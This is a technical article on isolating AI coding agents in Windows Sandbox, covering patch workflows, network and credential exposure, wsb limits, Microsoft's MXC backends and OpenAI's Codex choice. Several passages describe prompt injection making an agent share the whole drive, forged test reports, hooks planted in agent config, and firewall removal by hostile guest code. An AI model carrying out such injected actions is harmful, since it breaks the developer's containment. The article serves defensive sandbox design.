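On a company computer, a file like this may trigger a security alert. Malware sometimes hides in Windows Sandbox, so Elastic wrote a detection rule called *Windows Sandbox with Sensitive Configuration*. It looks for sandboxes started with networking explicitly enabled, write access to a host folder on the C: drive, or a logon command. The worked file has all three. The rule searches the text of the command that starts the sandbox, so it is most likely to catch settings passed on the command line. Elastic suggests that security teams list approved users as exceptions, and developers may want to ask for this in advance.

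Administrators can also override the file. According to Microsoft's *Policy CSP*, Windows has separate policies that allow or forbid networking and mapped folders in every sandbox on a computer.

### "Disable" or "Disabled"

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how to turn networking off. The configuration page gives the value as `Disable`, but an example on the command-line page uses `<Networking>Disabled</Networking>`. Using the wrong value could be dangerous, because if Windows ignores a value it does not recognise, the sandbox will start with networking on, which is the default.

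`Disable` is the spelling to use. It appears in the 2019 announcement, the current list of allowed values and a complete example in Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox sample configuration files*. `Disabled` appears only in the command-line example, and no one has published a test of it. It may be a typo, or the newer command-line tool may accept both.

Even the correct spelling has failed before. A reader of the 2019 announcement reported that preview build 18850 of Windows 10 ignored `<Networking>Disable</Networking>` while obeying the rest of the file. A test takes a few minutes:

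1. Save a configuration file that contains only `<Networking>Enable</Networking>` between the two `Configuration` tags, and open it.
2. In PowerShell inside the guest, run `Get-NetAdapter`, then `Test-NetConnection 1.1.1.1 -Port 443`, then `Resolve-DnsName example.com`. The first command lists network adapters, the second tries to connect to a public server by its numeric address, and the third looks up a website's address by name.
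3. Close the sandbox, change the value to `Disable` and repeat the commands.
4. Do the same with `Disabled`.

The test is valid only if the guest can connect with `Enable`. Otherwise, a company policy or a broken connection could be blocking access, and every spelling would appear to disable networking. If the guest can still connect with `Disabled`, Windows has ignored that value.

The numeric address matters because name lookup can fail while the connection works. A user in *Microsoft Sandbox lose network*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, had a sandbox that seemed offline until he entered a different name server by hand. A browser that can't open websites is poor evidence that the guest is isolated. Users should start the test sandbox the same way they will start the real session, whether from a file or from the command line, and repeat the test after a major Windows update.

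### A writable project, or a clone and a patch

The simplest way to give an agent the code is to map the project folder as writable. The agent then edits the real files, so the user can watch the changes in an editor on the host and won't lose them by accidentally closing the sandbox. Microsoft's sample file for coding maps `C:\CodingProjects` as writable, leaves networking on, and runs a script that installs Visual Studio Code.

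That sample is a bad template for an agent's configuration. A developer who follows it and keeps all their work in one folder gives the guest write access to every project, so one bad command could delete them all.

Mapping a single project limits the damage, but the changes remain after the sandbox closes, and some may contain code that later runs on the host. Docker's *Workspace trust*, written for users of Docker's agent sandboxes, lists several kinds of file that carry the same risk as Git hooks. Build files such as `package.json` and `Makefile` can run commands during an install or a build, and `.vscode/tasks.json` can run them when the developer opens the project in an editor. Files in `.github/workflows` run on a build server after a push.

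Docker recommends reviewing all of these as if they came from an untrusted contributor, before committing, building or opening the project. `git diff` does not show changes to hooks because they are inside the `.git` folder, so the developer has to check that folder separately. Putting the agent on its own Git branch doesn't help, since the guest can still write to the whole repository.

The example configuration file avoids the problem by never letting the guest write to the project. The agent gets a read-only copy of the code, works on a clone inside the guest, and returns a patch, a text file listing the lines it added and removed.

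**1. Pack the code on the host.** In the project folder, the developer commits any unfinished work and runs:

```
git bundle create C:\AgentBox\source\app.bundle main
```

A Git bundle is a single file containing a branch and its history. It leaves out untracked files, such as a `.env` file of passwords, which a read-only mapping of the project folder would expose. A bundle also avoids Git's ownership check, which may block cloning from the host's folders because they appear to the guest to belong to another user.

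**2. The setup script clones the repository in the guest at launch.** The clone is on the guest's disk, so a build that opens thousands of small files does not have to request each one from the host. This should make builds faster than in a mapped folder.

**3. The agent works in `C:\work\app`.** It can edit, install packages, commit and run tests there. If it deletes the whole folder, the developer loses that session's work but still has the project.

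**4. Write the patch.** In the guest, the developer or the agent runs:

```
git add -A
git diff --cached --binary --output=C:\out\change.patch origin/main
```

The first command gathers all changes, including new files, but skips anything Git is set to ignore in the project, such as downloaded packages. The second compares the result with the code as it arrived, even if the agent has made commits since. The `--output` option avoids redirection, because the older PowerShell in Windows saves redirected text in an encoding that Git can't read as a patch.

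**5. The developer closes the sandbox before reviewing the patch.** Hostile code in a running guest could replace the patch after the developer has read it.

**6. Review and apply the patch on the host.** The developer reads the patch in a plain text editor, then applies it to a new branch:

```
git switch -c agent-work main
git apply --stat C:\AgentBox\out\change.patch
git apply --index C:\AgentBox\out\change.patch
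```

The `--stat` option lists the affected files without changing anything, so an unexpected edit to a build file is easy to spot. By default, Git rejects a patch that would write outside the project.

A patch cannot contain a Git hook, because Git does not track its own `.git` folder, but it can contain a malicious build script or a new entry in `package-lock.json`, which lists the exact packages a JavaScript project downloads. If the developer accepts such an entry and runs `npm install` on the host, the package's install script runs there with the developer's full permissions. A developer who wants to run the changed code before finishing the review should use another sandbox.

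The output folder is also a risk, because hostile code can write anything there, including a program named to tempt the developer into running it. The developer should open only the patch and delete the rest.

This method takes more effort than a writable folder. The developer has to commit before starting, and bundles omit files stored with Git Large File Storage. The greatest risk is closing the window before writing the patch, which destroys the session's work. Less is lost if the agent is told to write a new patch after each task, which takes a second or two for a small repository. The extra steps are worthwhile for an unattended agent that installs packages. A writable folder is reasonable when the developer watches the agent, has a recent backup elsewhere and already plans to read every change.

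### The all-or-nothing network setting

An agent that uses a cloud model cannot work offline. According to Anthropic, Claude Code needs to reach `api.anthropic.com`, and users who sign in with a subscription rather than an API key also need `claude.ai` and `platform.claude.com`. A configuration file cannot allow only those addresses, because its networking setting turns access on or off for all destinations at once.

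Microsoft warns that untrusted programs may reach the internal network when networking is on. At home, that could include a router's settings page or a drive with family backups, and in an office it could include file servers and test databases with weak passwords. The guest is not logged in to any of these as the developer, but many internal services allow access from any computer that can reach them.

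The host's firewall probably can't filter Windows Sandbox's traffic. In January 2025 a user called issuant asked the VPN company Mullvad about *Windows Sandbox Leaks* (2025), and a Mullvad developer explained that traffic from Hyper-V virtual machines bypasses the normal Windows firewall rules. By then Microsoft had added a separate, more limited firewall for such machines, and Mullvad's app already used it. But the rules in Microsoft's documentation of that firewall identify their target by a VMCreatorId, which Windows Sandbox does not expose, so after some testing the Mullvad team concluded that filtering its traffic is most likely impossible. Mullvad had good reason to look for a way, because its product depends on blocking this traffic.

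The remaining option is a firewall inside the guest. MXC, Microsoft's open-source kit for running untrusted or AI-generated code in several kinds of sandbox, does this in its Windows Sandbox option, whose source code Holmwood (2026) traces in *MXC Internals*. MXC generates a `.wsb` file much like the one above, with a read-only folder of tools, a writable folder for exchanging files, graphics off and networking on. A program in the guest then deletes all existing firewall rules, allows connections to and from the host's address, and blocks everything else.

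Such rules stop an agent from reaching the internal network by mistake, and they stop malware that isn't designed to get around them. They are weak against a determined attacker because the guest's user is an administrator, so hostile code running under that account could remove them.

A coding agent can reach a cloud model from behind the guest's firewall through a proxy, a program that forwards network requests. The firewall lets the guest connect only to the proxy, which runs on the host and forwards requests only to the model provider. Environment variables can tell programs to use the proxy, but the firewall is still needed because programs can ignore those variables and connect directly.

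The proxy can also hold the API key and add it to each request. Hostile code in the guest then has no key to steal, although it can still run up charges until the session ends. If the proxy replaces any key that the guest supplies, hostile code can't send stolen files to an attacker's own account with the same provider. A filter that checks only the address would let those files through.

A local model removes the need for the internet. If it runs in the guest, the user can set `Networking` to `Disable`, which leaves the mapped folders as the only ordinary way for data to leave the sandbox. If it runs on the host, the guest still needs networking to reach it, and the setting allows the same broad access as before. A local model also keeps the code off a provider's servers. Isolation alone does not, because Claude Code sends prompts and the files it reads to the model with or without a sandbox.

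However, the guest is a poor place to run a capable model. At 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 GB for its parameters alone, and a 30-billion-parameter model needs 15 GB. The smaller model would therefore take up half the memory in the example file, before counting the guest's own Windows, the model's working memory or a build. With graphics sharing off, the model would also run slowly, on the main processor. Models of these sizes are much weaker at coding than the best cloud models, so a developer would give up a good deal of coding ability to keep the network closed.

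Without a connection, `npm install` fails as well, so the developer has to put every package the project needs in a mapped folder before the session. That is tolerable for a small project with settled dependencies. Most other work needs the network, so it is sensible to keep anything worth stealing out of the guest.

### API keys, sign-in tokens and session history

An agent in the guest needs at least a credential for its model. For Anthropic's models, this is either an API key or a subscription sign-in, according to Docker's instructions for Claude Code.

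An API key is a better choice than a subscription sign-in for a disposable machine. The developer can create a key for this purpose alone, give it a low spending limit and revoke it later. With a subscription, the developer has to sign in again in every new guest. The sign-in goes through a browser, and if that browser runs in the guest, hostile code may be able to steal the login to the whole account.

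The example file keeps the key in `key.txt` in the read-only kit folder, where the guest can't change it but can still copy it. The setup script also puts the key in an environment variable, which every program the agent starts inherits, including a malicious package's install script. If the network is on, that script can send the key out immediately, and the spending limit then caps the loss.

Most other credentials can stay on the host. An agent that pushes its own changes needs a GitHub token, but with the patch method the developer pushes from the host, so the token stays there. A company's private package registry may also require a token. The developer can avoid sharing it by downloading those packages on the host and adding them to the kit, though hostile code can then read the packages. Anthropic's cloud sessions instead use a GitHub proxy that keeps the real token outside the virtual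 machine and gives the agent limited credentials for the repository.

Claude Code keeps its settings and session history in the `.claude` folder in the user's profile. Closing the sandbox window deletes that folder from the guest, so the developer loses the record of what the agent tried and why, and cannot resume the conversation later.

The host's own `.claude` folder is one of the worst to map as writable, although doing so would also solve the sign-in problem. Anthropic warns that a session able to write to Claude Code's configuration can plant hooks, permission rules or MCP servers, which run without a sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code on the host. An attacker could do this without touching the project or escaping from Hyper-V.

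A safer way is to copy the history to the output folder just before closing:

```
robocopy C:\Users\WDAGUtilityAccount\.claude\projects C:\out\history /E
```

The guest's user is named `WDAGUtilityAccount`. The developer can read the copied history on the host or map it read-only into the next guest, where the setup script can restore it. The history may contain secrets that the agent printed, and any injected instructions the agent read will still be there when a later session resumes from it.

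After a session in which anything looked wrong, the developer should cancel the API key with the provider.

### How long until the agent can start

The developer has to wait for the sandbox to launch and for Git, Node.js and the agent to install. *Customize Windows Sandbox* (Maurer, 2021) explains that programs installed on the host are not available in the guest, so even a developer who already has all three must supply them again in every session.

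The only published setup time is for a much larger set of tools. *windows-sandbox-dev* takes 10 to 15 minutes each session to install eight programming languages, Microsoft's C++ build tools and various utilities through WinGet.

A small JavaScript project needs far less. The table below compares how many seconds three ways of supplying its tools take. The launch time is based on a single measurement by Ilgayev, and every other figure is an assumption. This assumes that the three downloads total 300 MB, the connection runs at 50 megabits per second, and the computer has a solid-state drive.

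| Step | Download each time | Prepared installers | Portable tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to an empty desktop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Download 300 MB | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Install or copy Git | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Install or copy Node.js | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Install or copy the agent | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Clone the project and start the agent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **143** | **95** | **40** |

In the first method, the setup script downloads everything each time. The tools are always current, but the wait depends on the connection. At 10 megabits per second, the download alone would take four minutes. This method also fails if networking is off, and if the script uses WinGet, it has to install WinGet first.

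Prepared installers are files the developer downloads once and keeps in the kit folder. Microsoft's volunteers and staff test WinGet packages in a similar way. Their script, which felipecrs (2020) contributed, downloads what WinGet needs to a folder on the host and maps it read-only into the sandbox. Microsoft's *Using SandboxTest.ps1* describes an option that forces a new download, so the script normally reuses the old files.

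Git and Node.js both come in portable versions that run from any folder without an installer, and the developer can install the agent once into `C:\AgentBox\kit\agent` and copy it from there. The worked file uses this method, which under these assumptions saves about 100 seconds per session compared with downloading. The method doesn't work for tools such as Visual Studio Build Tools, which many C++ and Rust projects need. Build Tools has to run its own installer, which can take many minutes even from files already on the disk.

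The kit needs occasional updates, since an old copy of Git or the agent may have known security flaws. A malicious program in the kit will be present in every later session. The read-only mapping keeps the guest from adding one, so the risk comes from what the developer downloads on the host.

None of these totals includes the project's own packages. For a small web project, `npm install` could plausibly take another minute, which is longer than everything else in the portable column combined. The developer can shorten this by keeping a cache of downloaded packages in the kit, but the guest still has to unpack them each time. Hyper-V-isolated containers avoid the repetition by saving the installed tools and packages in a reusable image, which Windows Sandbox has no supported way to do.

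## Running an agent's commands in Windows Sandbox from the host

A developer can avoid some of this setup by leaving the agent, its API key and its session history on the host and sending only commands into the sandbox. The agent contacts the cloud model from the host, so the developer can also turn off the sandbox's networking unless the project needs it.

Sending commands to Windows Sandbox from the host and getting results back is difficult because Microsoft designed the sandbox for interactive use. The tools for controlling it from another program are newer and incomplete.

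### What an agent needs from a command

When an agent runs a project's tests, the test program returns an exit code, a number that by convention is zero for success. The agent can tell from the exit code whether the tests passed, but to fix a failure it also needs the output, which names the failing test and the line where it stopped. A harness collects both the standard output stream, where programs normally send results, and the standard error stream, where they normally send warnings and errors.

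Some commands need input while they run. An installer may ask for a yes or no, and a debugger waits for an instruction after every step. Agents can often avoid the question with an option such as `--yes`, but not always.

Speed matters because agents run many commands. A half-second delay on each of 300 commands adds two and a half minutes to a session. The harness must also be able to stop a command that never finishes, such as a web server the agent has started and is waiting on.

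### A short session with wsb

The `wsb` tool comes with the newer sandbox app in Windows 11 24H2. The following session runs the tests of a small JavaScript project in `C:\AgentBox\app`, with Node.js in `C:\AgentBox\kit`.

```powershell
wsb start --config "<Configuration><ClipboardRedirection>Disable</ClipboardRedirection></Configuration>"
$id = "12345678-1234-1234-1234-1234567890AB"
wsb share --id $id -f C:\AgentBox\kit -s C:\kit
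wsb share --id $id -f C:\AgentBox\app -s C:\app
wsb connect --id $id
wsb exec --id $id -c "C:\kit\node\node.exe --test" -d C:\app -r ExistingLogin
wsb ip --id $id
wsb stop --id $id
```

`start` creates the sandbox and returns its identifier, which the user copies into `$id` in place of the example value. The `--config` option accepts the same settings as a configuration file, written as text on the command line. A program that controls `wsb` can add `--raw` to get each reply as JSON, which is easier to parse.

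`share` makes a host folder visible in the running guest. The guest can only read the folder unless the user adds `--allow-write`, which is a safer default than in a configuration file. Microsoft documents no command to stop sharing a folder, so the user should assume that the guest keeps access until the sandbox stops.

Both folders can be read-only here because the agent edits the project on the host with its own file tools. A malicious package in the guest then cannot plant a Git hook in the project. But many builds write to the project folder, so for those the guest must first copy the project to its own disk.

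`connect` opens a remote desktop window onto the guest. `exec` runs a command there, in this case Node's built-in test runner. The `-d` flag sets the folder the command runs in, and `-r` sets the account it runs under. `ip` prints the guest's network address, which is useful only if another program needs to connect to the guest.

`stop` ends the sandbox and closes its window. Microsoft mentions no confirmation prompt, so a script should first copy out anything worth keeping. `list` shows the identifier, status and running time of the user's sandboxes. After a crash, a harness can use it to find a sandbox it left running.

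### Missing output and the open window

If a test run through `wsb exec` fails, the agent gets a non-zero exit code and no explanation. According to Microsoft's `wsb` reference, `exec` does not support process input or output, so the host can't retrieve what a command prints or respond to its prompts.

With `ExistingLogin`, a command runs as the user signed in to the guest, and it fails unless that user has an active session. `connect` creates one by opening the remote desktop window, so an agent that works overnight needs a sandbox window on the host's desktop. This is a nuisance on a laptop and a bigger problem on a build server, where there may be nobody signed in to the host.

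The alternative, `System`, needs no window and runs the command as the guest's SYSTEM account. That account has its own profile folder, so a tool set up under the ordinary guest account may not find its settings. Graphical programs won't normally appear on the desktop, and Git may refuse to open a repository that the other account created. Using `System` adds little security risk because the ordinary guest user is already an administrator and neither account has any rights on the host. Using one account for the whole session is simplest.

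Each `exec` command also starts a new process, so if the agent changes folder or sets an environment variable in one command, the change doesn't carry over to the next. A wrapper around `exec` has to store the current folder and pass it with `-d` each time.

The harness could stop a hung command by using another `exec` to run `taskkill`, the Windows command for ending a program. `wsb` has no command for this other than stopping the whole sandbox.

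Microsoft's reference still listed both the missing output and the need for a session in June 2026, more than a year and a half after the release of 24H2. Microsoft distributes the sandbox app through its Store, so a fix could arrive without a new version of Windows. A user can check with one command:

```powershell
wsb exec --id $id -c "cmd.exe /c echo hello" -r System
```

If `hello` doesn't appear in the host's terminal, command output still isn't reaching the host. Wrapping `wsb` in a library doesn't by itself fix this. *wsbx 0.1.0*, for example, lets Rust programs start and control a sandbox, but its documentation refers readers to Microsoft's page for how the commands behave.

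### Output through a shared folder

The simplest workaround is for the guest to write its output to a folder that the host can read. The harness creates two more folders on the host. It shares `C:\AgentBox\jobs` as read-only and `C:\AgentBox\out` as writable. For each command, it writes a short script to the jobs folder, such as `17.cmd`:

```bat
@echo off
set "PATH=C:\kit\node;%PATH%"
cd /d C:\app
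node --test > C:\out\17.out 2> C:\out\17.err
exit %ERRORLEVEL%
```

The fourth line sends standard output to one file and standard error to another. The last line passes the test program's exit code back to `exec`. The harness then runs the script and reads the two files:

```powershell
wsb exec --id $id -c "cmd.exe /c C:\jobs\17.cmd" -r ExistingLogin
Get-Content C:\AgentBox\out\17.out, C:\AgentBox\out\17.err
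```

Putting the command in a file also avoids common quoting errors. Otherwise, a command with quotation marks would have to pass through PowerShell, `wsb` and the guest's command prompt, each with its own quoting rules.

Reading two small files takes very little time, so most of the delay comes from `exec` itself. Microsoft gives no figure for that. A developer can measure it by timing a command that does nothing:

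```powershell
Measure-Command { wsb exec --id $id -c "cmd.exe /c exit 0" -r ExistingLogin }
```

During a long build, the harness can reread the output file every half second to follow progress. Many programs buffer their output to a file and write it in large blocks, so a healthy build may look frozen. The harness can supply input only by putting the answers in a file beforehand for the script to read. This works for an installer with two known questions but not for a debugger.

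This method's main advantage is that it works with networking off. But it gives the guest a writable folder, and any program in the guest can change the files there. A malicious package could replace a failing test report with a passing one, or add instructions that divert the model from its task. Output from hostile code is untrustworthy however it reaches the host, but a shared folder also lets the guest leave unexpected files. The harness should open only the expected files, limit how much it reads, and never run anything from the folder.

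### A helper program reached over the network

For live output and input, the guest can run a helper program that accepts commands over a network connection. The setup script starts the helper. The harness gets the guest's address from `wsb ip` and sends commands to the helper for the rest of the session. The helper starts each command, forwards its output as it appears, passes input to it and reports the exit code. Since both ends are on the same computer, each message should take a few milliseconds at most.

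The helper can be an SSH server, the standard program for running commands on a remote computer, instead of custom software. It does all of this and also encrypts the connection and checks who is connecting, but the developer has to install it in every new sandbox and allow it through the guest's firewall.

This method requires networking, so only the guest's own firewall can block access to the internet and the local network, and hostile code can switch that firewall off.

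The connection also gives hostile code a program on the host to attack. Because the code has full control of the guest, it can take over the helper and send malformed messages to the host program that reads them. A bug in that program could let an attacker run code with the developer's permissions without breaking Hyper-V. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox for Codex partly because of the need to build a bridge between host and guest.

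| | `exec` alone | `exec` with a shared folder | Network helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output | No | After the command ends, or by rereading the file | As it appears |
| Input | No | Only if prepared in advance | Yes |
| Sandbox networking | Can stay off | Can stay off | Must be on |
| Added exposure | Little | One folder the guest can write to | Network access, and a host program that reads the guest's messages |

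The shared folder is the better choice for most unattended work. Agents rarely need interactive input, and a closed network prevents most theft of code or keys.

### WindowsSandboxMcp

WindowsSandboxMcp is a small open-source MCP server that offers `wsb` to an agent as a set of tools. Any harness that supports MCP servers can use it. Its package page, *WindowsSandboxMcp 1.0.1*, calls the project experimental and describes one source file that wraps the `wsb` command, another that builds a higher-level interface on top, and others that define the tools the model can call.

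Most of its features manage the session. It checks for an active session by looking at the programs running on the host, prevents the agent from starting a second sandbox, and detects when the guest is ready for commands. It also opens the remote desktop connection so the developer doesn't have to, but the host still needs a desktop to show the window on.

The server's listed features do not include capturing output, so an agent using it would probably have to redirect output to a shared folder itself, as in the script above.

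A more general problem with this design is that an MCP server adds tools without removing any. The harness still has its own shell tool, which runs commands on the host. If the developer leaves that tool on, the model can call it by mistake instead of the sandbox tool. The developer has to disable the harness's shell tool in its settings and restrict its file tools as well.

The model also should not decide what to share. If it can call `wsb share` with any path, an injected instruction could make it share the whole C: drive with write access. Microsoft makes the same point in *Microsoft Execution Containers*, its October 2026 announcement of the finished version of MXC: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." The developer should set the list of folders before the session, and the harness should refuse any others.

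### How MXC runs commands in Windows Sandbox

MXC includes a more complete version of the network helper. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced the kit in June 2026, along with plans to let companies set rules for what agents may do. A harness gives MXC a command and a policy that sets which files, network access and parts of the user interface the command may use. MXC runs the command in one of several kinds of sandbox, called backends, and returns the output, errors and exit code. Its stable default on Windows is a process-level sandbox with no virtual machine. The `windows_sandbox` backend uses Windows Sandbox instead.

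Holmwood read the source code in the week of the June preview and found three programs behind this option: a client called `wxc-exec`, a long-lived program on the host that manages the virtual machine, and a helper inside the guest. A command passes through them roughly like this:

1. The harness calls the client with a command and a policy.
2. If no sandbox is running, the host program writes a configuration file and opens Windows Sandbox with it.
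3. The guest signs in and runs `bootstrap.cmd`, which starts the helper.
4. The host program opens four network connections to the helper: one for control messages and one each for input, output and errors.
5. The helper restricts the guest's firewall so that only the host is reachable.
6. The helper runs the command, and its output travels back to the client over the separate connections.

Separate connections let the harness tell errors from ordinary output. They also keep a command that prints thousands of lines from delaying a control message.

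None of the four connections uses encryption, which is noted as a possible concern in a code comment. This probably matters little, because the traffic stays on a virtual network inside one computer, and hostile code in the guest could read the messages at the helper's end even if MXC encrypted them. It matters more that the host program correctly handles whatever the helper sends.

#### Files

The generated configuration file maps three host folders into the sandbox. The guest has read-only access to the helper's folder and to a Python installation on the host. It can write to the third, a "rendezvous" folder that holds the bootstrap script and logs.

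The project is not among the three folders, although MXC policies can list files that a command may read or change. Windows applies a configuration file only at launch, so a running sandbox could not pick up new folders when the next command arrived with a different policy. The host program would have to restart the sandbox or share the folders another way. Before using this backend, a developer should check that a command can access the project and can't access a folder the policy leaves out.

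Python is also the only language tool the file supplies, so an agent working in JavaScript or C# would have to bring its own tools into the guest.

The file doesn't configure the clipboard or the microphone, so the guest shares both with the host by default. Microsoft could easily disable this sharing, because a command that communicates with the host over a network connection needs neither.

#### Network

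The helper's firewall rules allow connections only with the host, so `npm install` fails unless the developer runs a proxy there or supplies the packages in advance.

The guest can still try to connect to any port on the host. Developers often run test databases and web servers on their machines, some without a password, and expect connections only from that same machine. The guest can't reach a service that accepts connections only from the host itself, but it may be able to reach one that listens on every network address, depending on the host's firewall.

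In June, MXC offered no finer control over network traffic. Microsoft wrote in the project's README that Windows did not yet support policies that block outbound traffic or filter it by destination. The firewall rules were part of the `windows_sandbox` backend, and developers could not adjust them for each command.

#### Reuse between commands

The host program keeps the sandbox open and reuses it for the next command, presumably to save time. If a fresh sandbox takes about ten seconds to open, as in Ilgayev's measurement, an agent that opened a new one for each of 200 commands would spend about 33 minutes waiting. Reusing the sandbox also lets the agent use packages it installed with earlier commands.

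However, Holmwood warns that one script's side effects can carry over into the next. A malicious package could remove the firewall rules or alter the guest's copy of the compiler, and every later command would run in that environment. Reusing the sandbox within one task is reasonable, since the commands need to build on each other. Between tasks, the developer should close the sandbox and let MXC start a new one.

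In June, MXC had an interface for controlling each stage of a sandbox's life, from creation to removal, but only a different backend supported it. The `windows_sandbox` backend used the simpler interface for single commands, while the host program kept the machine running in the background. A developer could easily assume, mistakenly, that each command got a clean machine.

The cleanup code could also close a sandbox that the user had opened for another purpose, and everything in it would be lost. This is because it closed the sandbox with `taskkill /F /IM`, which forces every program with a given name to quit.

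#### Start times

Neither Holmwood nor Microsoft gives cold or warm start times for `windows_sandbox`. A cold start has to start Windows Sandbox, which probably takes ten seconds or more, and then start the helper and make the connections. A warm start only exchanges messages with a running machine, so it should take well under a second. A developer can measure both by closing any open sandbox and then running a trivial Python command through `wxc-exec` twice.

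### Its status since MXC 1.0

In June, a developer had to add the `--experimental` option to use `windows_sandbox`. The README also warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", and that some policies the kit generated allowed too much. According to a later copy of the README, by August Microsoft had moved the macOS backend to the stable list but still listed `windows_sandbox` as experimental.

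Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on 7 October 2026 and a patch on 17 October. The personal reference note *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* records that Microsoft removed the warning about security boundaries on 6 October without changing any backend. The note still lists Windows Sandbox as an alternative to the default on Windows and says the virtual machine backends remain experimental. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) also reports that Microsoft's overview marks the micro-VM backends as experimental.

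Neither account specifically gives the status of `windows_sandbox` after the release. It was experimental in August and most likely still is, since there is no sign that Microsoft promoted it. A developer can check by running a command without the `--experimental` option.

The release did change how programs use MXC. Developers can now choose between software development kits for Rust, .NET and Node.js, and Microsoft has promised to keep the interface compatible throughout version 1. A program can wait for a command to finish and then read its output, or exchange input and output with it while it runs. It can also give the command a simulated terminal, which some interactive tools require. Support for these options varies between backends.

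The internal details are less certain, because the four connections, the firewall rules, the reused machine and the blunt cleanup come from the June code, which Microsoft has since changed heavily. One commenter on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, said that a month of MXC development changed more lines than two or three years of work on runc, a widely used container program. Microsoft may have fixed any of these faults or introduced new ones.

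Other commenters in that October discussion doubted the quality of the code, and one claimed to have escaped from an MXC sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. Those doubts matter less for `windows_sandbox` than for the default, because Hyper-V provides most of the separation in `windows_sandbox`. They still apply to the host program, which has to read messages from a guest that may be hostile.

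Microsoft and other developers are also putting their effort into MXC's process-level containers rather than `windows_sandbox`. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft will soon let companies manage these containers through Intune, its service for administering work computers. GitHub built the local sandbox in its Copilot agent on MXC, but without a virtual machine. Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider* describes a tool that runs commands from a local project in MXC, and the tool's first version also uses the process-level default. Because so few people rely on `windows_sandbox`, its faults could go unfixed for longer.

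### MXC's micro-VM options

MXC has two other experimental backends that use a separate kernel but start much faster. Each runs commands in a micro-VM, a virtual machine stripped down to run one workload.

NanVix starts a very small operating system from a saved memory snapshot. According to its documentation, as reported in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, it takes about 100 milliseconds from launch to running code and uses about 100 MB of memory. At that speed, starting 200 fresh machines would take about 20 seconds, so an agent could use a clean one for every command.

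With NanVix, the guest has no live access to host folders, so MXC copies the permitted files into a temporary folder for the guest and copies the writable ones back afterwards. In the June code, it copied them back even when the command returned an error code, but not after a crash or a timeout. Skipping the copy in those cases protects the project from a half-finished operation, but an agent whose build times out gets no files back. The 100 milliseconds probably excludes the copying, which could take far longer for a project with tens of thousands of package files.

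Hyperlight runs a language interpreter in a micro-VM with only the parts of an operating system that the interpreter needs. Holmwood found support for Python in June and for Node.js as well by October. Before each run, MXC restores the machine to a snapshot taken after the interpreter has loaded, so one script can't affect the next through the machine's memory. Scripts can use selected host folders, and changes to writable folders persist. MXC reports how long each restore and each run took, but Holmwood gives no typical values.

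| | `windows_sandbox` | NanVix | Hyperlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | Full Windows | Minimal operating system | Language interpreter with a minimal system |
| Host files | Folders mapped at launch | Copied in, then copied back | Selected folders, read-only or writable |
| Between commands (June code) | Same machine continues | New machine from a snapshot on Windows | Machine returns to a snapshot |
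| Stated start time | None | About 100 milliseconds | None |

Neither micro-VM runs Windows. They suit an agent that needs to try a short script or process a data file, but they can't run Visual Studio's build tools, test a Windows installer or open a desktop application. `windows_sandbox` is MXC's only option with a separate kernel for that work, but it starts more slowly and reuses the same machine.

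## OpenAI's decision not to use Windows Sandbox for Codex

OpenAI faced the same trade-off before Microsoft released MXC, and decided against Windows Sandbox. Daniel Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) dates OpenAI's engineering account, by David Wiesen, to 13 May 2026. Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, and Gadget Hacks reports that OpenAI merged an early version of its own sandbox in late October, so the company probably ruled out Windows Sandbox within about two months of his arrival.

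At that time, Codex users on Windows either approved nearly every command or gave Codex full access. OpenAI wanted a middle setting, in which Codex could read files almost anywhere, write only in the project folder, and stay off the internet unless the user allowed it. macOS and Linux come with tools that can enforce such limits on a single command and everything it starts. Wiesen considered three candidates for a Windows equivalent.

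AppContainer was too narrow for a coding agent, which may run any compiler or package manager. Mandatory Integrity Control gives files and programs a trust level and stops low-trust programs from changing higher-trust files. To let Codex write to the user's project, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as low-trust, which would have let every other low-trust program on the computer write to it too.

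Wiesen called Windows Sandbox "a much stronger box" than AppContainer and considered it far more compatible with ordinary software. He still rejected it for three reasons: Codex has to work on the user's actual code, tools and environment; a separate desktop needs setup and a bridge to the host; and Windows Home does not include the feature. He did not list startup time as a reason.

### The user's own code, tools and environment

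The objection about code is the weakest part of Wiesen's case, because a writable mapped folder lets the guest edit the user's actual checkout, the working copy of a project's files. This is less safe than OpenAI's own sandbox, though, because the whole mapped folder is writable. OpenAI's sandbox lets Codex change a project but blocks writes to its `.git` folder, which stops the agent from planting a Git hook.

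Tools and environment are a much bigger obstacle. A typical project might depend on a particular version of Python, a test database running on the same computer, and a login to the company's package registry. A command running on the host can use all of these immediately. In a guest, the developer has to install, copy or reconnect each one, and may not notice a missing one until a build fails.

Any virtual machine has this problem, but it matters less in one that keeps its contents, because developers can set up their tools once and even move all their work there. According to *Windows*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, users can work this way by running Codex in WSL2, which runs Linux in a lightweight virtual machine. OpenAI suggests this for people whose code and tools are already in WSL2, and advises them to keep their repositories there because working in Windows folders can be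 slower.

OpenAI objects to an agent working in a different environment from its user, not to virtual machines in general. Windows Sandbox makes that difference especially large because it deletes the agent's environment after every session.

### Setup and the bridge to the host

Windows Sandbox has to be set up again in every session, while an ordinary virtual machine needs most of its setup only once. Repeating the setup is tolerable for a small project with portable tools, but waiting for something like Visual Studio Build Tools to install each time would be hard to accept in a product people open dozens of times a week.

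The bridge is needed only if the agent stays on the host and sends its commands into the guest. Codex would have needed one because its harness runs on the developer's computer as a command-line tool, an editor extension or a desktop app. Windows Sandbox makes building one harder than necessary because `wsb exec` returns no output, as Microsoft acknowledges. Microsoft's engineers later built such a bridge for MXC, so it is possible.

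The sandbox OpenAI built is still complex. Besides Codex itself, it has one program for setup and another for launching commands, and Wiesen admits that it is "not a particularly simple system". OpenAI would have had to write a good deal of code either way, and the bridge would not have given Codex access to the user's installed tools.

A developer who runs all of Codex inside Windows Sandbox doesn't need a bridge, but still has to do the setup and get the finished code out.

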